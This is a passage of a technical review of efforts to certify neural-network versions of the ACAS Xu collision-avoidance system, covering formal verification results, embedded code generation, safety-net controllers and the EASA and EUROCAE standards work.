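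Bak and Tran's results also count against the chosen speeds. Damour and colleagues fixed each aircraft's speed at a little over 400 ft/s, arguing that decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters at the same altitude. In the collisions, the ownship was slow, averaging 133 ft/s, and the intruder was fast, averaging 998 ft/s and never flying below 927 ft/s. These speeds are far from the pair that the Toulouse group checked. The same turn moves a slow aircraft less far, so similar decisions are not enough to show that lower speeds are safe.

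The simulations also suggest that the defeater would be hard to answer by random testing. Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters when the aircraft started at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one in 21 million, when they started at different heights and were closing vertically. Engineers comparing the networks with the table could easily miss such cases unless they knew where to look.

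Bak and Tran proved a rounded version of the system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof has a gap because they checked for collisions only once per second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s would cross the 1,000 ft collision zone in less than half a second.

They suggest that rounding could help with certification, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. In the Toulouse design, engineers could round each measurement to the nearest grid point and then test the network by running it at every grid point, so they would no longer need solvers or Property 1. But the safety net would have to store every point of disagreement. For decreasing128, that is about 4% of the table, or roughly 200 MB, well above the 120 MB limit for older avionics. Property 1 is a looser test, which helps keep the controller small.

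### Argument patterns for a standard still in draft

The 2021 case is an argument for compliance with an older standard, ARP4754A. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and three colleagues from the earlier study presented assurance case patterns, which are reusable arguments that engineers complete with evidence from their own project. They tied the patterns to the objectives of the coming standard for machine learning in aviation and applied them to ACAS Xu.

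The patterns could make the argument useful beyond one collision-avoidance system. But Gabreau and colleagues describe them as their free interpretation of an unpublished draft, and warn that parts may have to change to match the final text.

More than four years later, the standard is still not final. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE has been working on it since 2019, as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The committee's slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. But in late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Three companion reports, with supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, are due by the end of June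 2027. Anyone who wants to use the 2022 patterns will have to compare them with the published standard, and the authorities will also have to accept that standard as a way to show compliance.

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has detailed guidance on machine learning but no finished rules. It published Issue 02 of its concept paper on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The guidance covers Level 1 applications, which assist people, and Level 2 applications, which work in a team with them. A drone that turns automatically on a network's advice may not fit either level. The slides list advanced automation and an Issue 03 of the concept paper as part of the agency's work for 2024–2027.

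EASA's formal rulemaking produced its first drafts in November 2025, when the agency opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, a set of specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and sets out a general framework. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring that framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as "proposed".

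## Later work: varying speeds, embedded code and an open reimplementation

The Toulouse researchers continued their engineering work while the committee drafted its standard. In 2021 they had checked the networks at only one pair of speeds and had not run any of the design on aircraft hardware. By late 2023 they had results on varying speeds and on running the design on aircraft hardware. A team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) later built similar controllers for two simplified collision-avoidance systems and released the code.

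### Checking every pair of speeds

ANITI's November 2023 slides report two checks of Property 1, which requires that within a box, a network give only advisories found at the box's corners. One check fixes both speeds and covers 304,000 boxes. The other lets the speeds vary and covers all 36.784 million boxes.

| Network | Time, fixed speeds | Boxes proved | Time, varying speeds | Boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
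| Earlier Stanford networks | 5 days | 84% | More than a year | – |
| Adversarial | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
| Corner | 32 hours | 90% | More than a month | – |
| deellip | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

These figures are comparable with one another but not with those of 2021, which differ widely for the earlier Stanford networks.

The slides give only the names of the three new variants. Adversarial training usually means searching, for each training example, for a small change to the input that makes the network's error as large as possible, then training the network on the changed input. This makes the output steadier around each grid point, which matters here because ordinary training on the table ignores the space between points. "Corner" may refer to the corners of the boxes.

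The name "deellip" almost certainly refers to DEEL-LIP, the DEEL project's software library for training networks whose output can change only at a bounded rate. For such a network *f* there is a known constant *L*, the Lipschitz constant, such that for any two inputs *x* and *y*:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

Suppose *L* is 1 for each of the five costs and no point in a box is more than 0.1 from its centre, in the network's scaled units. Then no cost in the box can differ from its value at the centre by more than 0.1. If strong left costs 0.2 at the centre and every other advisory costs at least 0.5, strong left stays at or below 0.3 throughout the box and the others stay at or above 0.4. One run of the network at the centre is therefore enough to prove that the network gives strong left everywhere in the box. Ordinary networks also have a maximum slope, but it is usually too steep for the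 same argument to work.

This probably explains why the check took 26 minutes instead of 17 hours. However, the table's costs jump in places, and a network with a limited slope cannot follow a jump closely, which may be why the deellip networks passed slightly fewer boxes than the adversarial ones. The difference is small, and engineers who expect to retrain and recheck their networks several times would probably accept it to wait three days instead of 29.

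For both variants, the share of proved boxes hardly changes when the speeds vary. This makes it more reasonable to extrapolate from fixed speeds, but it also means the number of unproved boxes grows almost in proportion to the total. The adversarial networks leave 2.43 million boxes unproved. With five coordinates per corner, each box takes 40 bytes, so the list of bounds alone would take about 97 MB, compared with 104 MB for the deellip networks. The stored costs, at ten bytes per grid point and at least one grid point per box, would add at least 24 MB for the adversarial networks.

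The total of about 121 MB would take up all 120 MB available on older avionics and is far more than the few megabytes the networks need. It also covers only encounters in which the time to loss of vertical separation is zero, since 36.784 million is exactly 121 times the number of boxes at fixed speeds.

A better storage format would remove most of the list. The boxes form a regular grid, so a program could number them and use one bit for each to record whether it passed. The bits would take 4.6 MB, and the check module would need to read only one of them. The stored costs would then take up most of the space. If the other nine values of the vertical-separation time had as many failures, the total would still be at least 290 MB. They may well have fewer, because the system has less reason to order a turn when the aircraft will remain vertically separated for some time.

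### Code for the flight computer

Damour and colleagues ended their 2021 paper with a plan to run the hybrid controller on an embedded board. Two members of that team, Gauffriau and Pagetti, then helped build a tool that could produce the code for the networks. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes this tool, which turns a trained network into C code whose worst-case execution time engineers can bound. Engineers need this bound because an aircraft system must deliver its answer on time in every case.

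ACETONE reads a file that describes the network's layers and weights. It orders the layers so that each one runs after those whose results it needs, then fills in a C template for each layer and writes the weights into the code as constants. The result is a fixed sequence of loops whose repetition counts are known in advance. A separate tool, OTAWA, examines the compiled program and calculates an upper limit on its running time for a particular processor. According to ANITI's slides, the C code's outputs match those of the training software to about one part in a million.

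The slides also compare ACETONE with two other code generators, Keras2C and uTVM, on the decreasing128 network from the 2021 study.

| Code generator | Measured time (cycles) | Worst-case bound (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| ACETONE | 533,767 | 6,128,253 |
| Keras2C | 1,104,134 | 36,838,054 |
| uTVM, static version | 681,708 | 6,765,413 |

Keras2C's code takes twice as long to run as ACETONE's, but its bound is six times as high. The code calls each layer through a function pointer, a variable holding the address of the code to run next. OTAWA cannot determine which layer a pointer leads to, so it assumes the slowest layer every time. This raises the bound especially for decreasing128, whose layers differ greatly in size. ACETONE's advantage over uTVM is smaller and depends on the network. uTVM's code ran faster on two image-recognition networks in the same test.

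At a clock speed of 1 GHz, 533,767 cycles take about half a millisecond. Handling thirty intruders would take about 16 milliseconds of the one second available, which leaves plenty of time to evaluate several possible states for each.

The team measured running times on an ARM Cortex-A15 processor but calculated the bounds for a simpler ARM chip, the lpc2138, because OTAWA cannot model the Cortex-A15. The bounds therefore show which style of code is easier to analyse, but they do not limit the running time on the Cortex-A15. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) report in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* that OTAWA still could not model their target, a board with four Cortex-A15 cores.

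Their extension divides a network's layers among several cores, since aircraft makers are moving to multi-core processors and are not yet ready to fly dedicated AI chips. On an image network with parallel branches, four cores reduced the running time by 8% overall and by 31% in the branched part. The method would not speed up a single ACAS Xu network, because each layer needs the result of the one before. Engineers could instead have each core handle a different intruder, but they would have to allow for delays when several cores use the memory at once. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues left these delays out of their analysis and covered them with a safety margin.

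All of the ACAS Xu timings are for a network alone. No published test appears to run the whole hybrid controller, with its check module and safety net, on a board. The missing parts could take longer to run than the network. If the check module compared each measurement with 2.4 million failed boxes one by one, it would need millions of operations, while the network needs about half a million cycles. A bitmap or a search tree would solve this, but someone would still have to build it and bound its running time.

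### The German controllers

Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, used a simpler safety net that stores the individual grid points where the networks fail. They also built a tool, Advisory Viewer, because people still inspect such systems by hand during certification. It plots the networks' decisions as any two inputs vary and updates the plot immediately when the user changes another input.

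In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied which networks give the smallest controller. They used HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. These open-source models were inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. They come from *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, in which Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used them to prove that networks can keep aircraft apart throughout an encounter.

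HCAS has 40 networks, each covering 53,792 grid points, and VCAS has nine, each covering about 4.05 million. Christensen and colleagues trained networks with three types of neuron, two to seven hidden layers and 25 to 200 neurons per layer, repeating each training run five times. They then ran every network at every grid point and stored the points where it was wrong, along with the correct advisories. In flight, the controller would round the measured state to the nearest grid point and look it up among the stored exceptions. If it found no match, it would use the network's answer.

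The best networks had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 ReLU neurons each. For the final controllers, Christensen and colleagues chose three layers of 100 neurons for HCAS and five layers of 100 for VCAS.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points answered correctly by the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
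| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The VCAS exceptions take up so much space partly because the search tree that holds them uses about 280 bytes per point. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the whole VCAS controller to about 20 MiB. A few inaccurate networks may also add to the size. In the training study, the typical VCAS network made far fewer errors than the typical HCAS network, yet the final VCAS average is worse.

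Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB table of ACAS Xu and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. The comparison is misleading because HCAS and VCAS have much smaller tables of their own. Across all the networks, HCAS has 2.15 million grid points and VCAS has 36.5 million. A plain list of the best advisory at every point, at one byte each, would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. These lists would give the same advisories as the controllers in less than half the space. The study shows how to build such a controller, but the networks save no memory at this scale.

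The German study also calls into question Damour and colleagues' choice of regression over classification. In the study, classification reduced the median share of points to store by at least a factor of ten compared with regression, especially for small networks. Christensen and colleagues point out that the Toulouse group had tried classification on only one network, a wide one designed for regression. Their result supports the suspicion that the 2021 classifier was poorly trained. But the real system may be unable to use the better compression, because a classifier does not provide the costs that ACAS Xu combines.

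The errors in HCAS also likely come from the jump in the measured angle between −180 and 180 degrees, a problem Bak and Tran found in the early Stanford networks. Christensen and colleagues suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead, which would remove the jump. The Toulouse team could do the same.

Christensen and colleagues have released the trained networks, the stored exceptions and the code needed to reproduce their results. For the 2021 study, by contrast, other researchers have to infer basic details such as the number of layers.

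### Agreement at points and agreement over boxes

The German guarantee is stricter than Property 1 at a grid point, because the controller must give the table's advisory for that exact point. The German check also needs no solver, and Christensen and colleagues could apply it to every vertical-separation time in HCAS.

Between grid points, the German guarantee depends entirely on rounding. HCAS has grid distances at 5,000 and 7,000 ft, and its grid angles are 9 degrees apart. If an intruder is 6,400 ft away and 24 degrees to the left, the controller rounds this to 7,000 ft and 27 degrees. Its advisory is correct for the rounded position but may not be good enough for the real one. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original table-based systems interpolate costs between grid points. If so, a controller that rounds can differ from the original even when the two agree at every grid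 point. The Toulouse method evaluates the network at the measured position and limits the network's output throughout the box, though it does not reproduce interpolation exactly either.

Rounding errors affect both methods but are easier to handle in the German one. If two advisories have almost equal scores, a flight computer might not select the same one as the workstation that ran the check. Engineers could repeat the check with the flight code. If each run takes half a millisecond, as estimated for decreasing128, checking all the HCAS points would take about 18 minutes and the VCAS points about five hours.

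### Which EASA objectives the German design could meet

Gabreau and colleagues had tied the Toulouse argument to a draft industry standard. Christensen and colleagues instead used Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, which lists objectives that an applicant should meet. Three matter most to their argument:

- **LM-04** asks for measurable limits on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Statistical limits are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues answer that the controller's error is zero at every grid point, and that rounding turns every input into a grid point.
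- **LM-10** asks the applicant to verify the trained network against its requirements. Here the table is the requirement, and the check compares the network with all of it.
- **IMP-11** asks for the same verification once the network is part of the working system.

The case for LM-10 is strong if EASA accepts the table as the requirement. The case for LM-04 also depends on EASA accepting the rounding to the nearest grid point, because the zero error does not measure how well that point represents the real encounter. The case for IMP-11 is the least complete, because the published timings come from a desktop workstation and a manufacturer would have to repeat the check on the flight computer.

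The proposed Issue 03 would split LM-04 into two objectives, one to meet before training and one to meet afterwards. The exhaustive check addresses the second. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that statistical limits remain too loose for the first, so an applicant would still need a way to meet it.

They also assume that a pilot judges whether each advisory is safe before following it, so the argument would not necessarily apply to a drone that turns without waiting for a human.

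Christensen and colleagues followed MLEAP, an EASA research project on approving machine learning, in defining the range of conditions in which the system must work. They say MLEAP's 2024 report used ACAS Xu and HCAS as examples and defined those conditions by the network's inputs, such as distance and speed. This makes it easy to show that a check covers every permitted input, but it leaves out conditions such as weather and the pilot's reaction time.

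Christensen and colleagues warn against treating the sizes they report as estimates for a certified system. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 ft/s, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots (about 1,013 ft/s). They estimate that, at a similar grid spacing, the full range of conditions would give each network about 1.2 billion points instead of 53,792. Even if the networks were still correct at 99.65% of those points, storing the exceptions for 40 networks would take about 3.5 GB at 21 bytes each.

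The actual ACAS Xu tables are much coarser. On the grid that Boniol and colleagues describe, each network would cover about 9 million points, and the same error rate would leave only about 33 MB of exceptions in total. But the networks would probably make more errors on that grid. An HCAS network has one parameter for every 2.5 grid points it must reproduce, while decreasing128 has one for every 318 and gets about 4% of them wrong.
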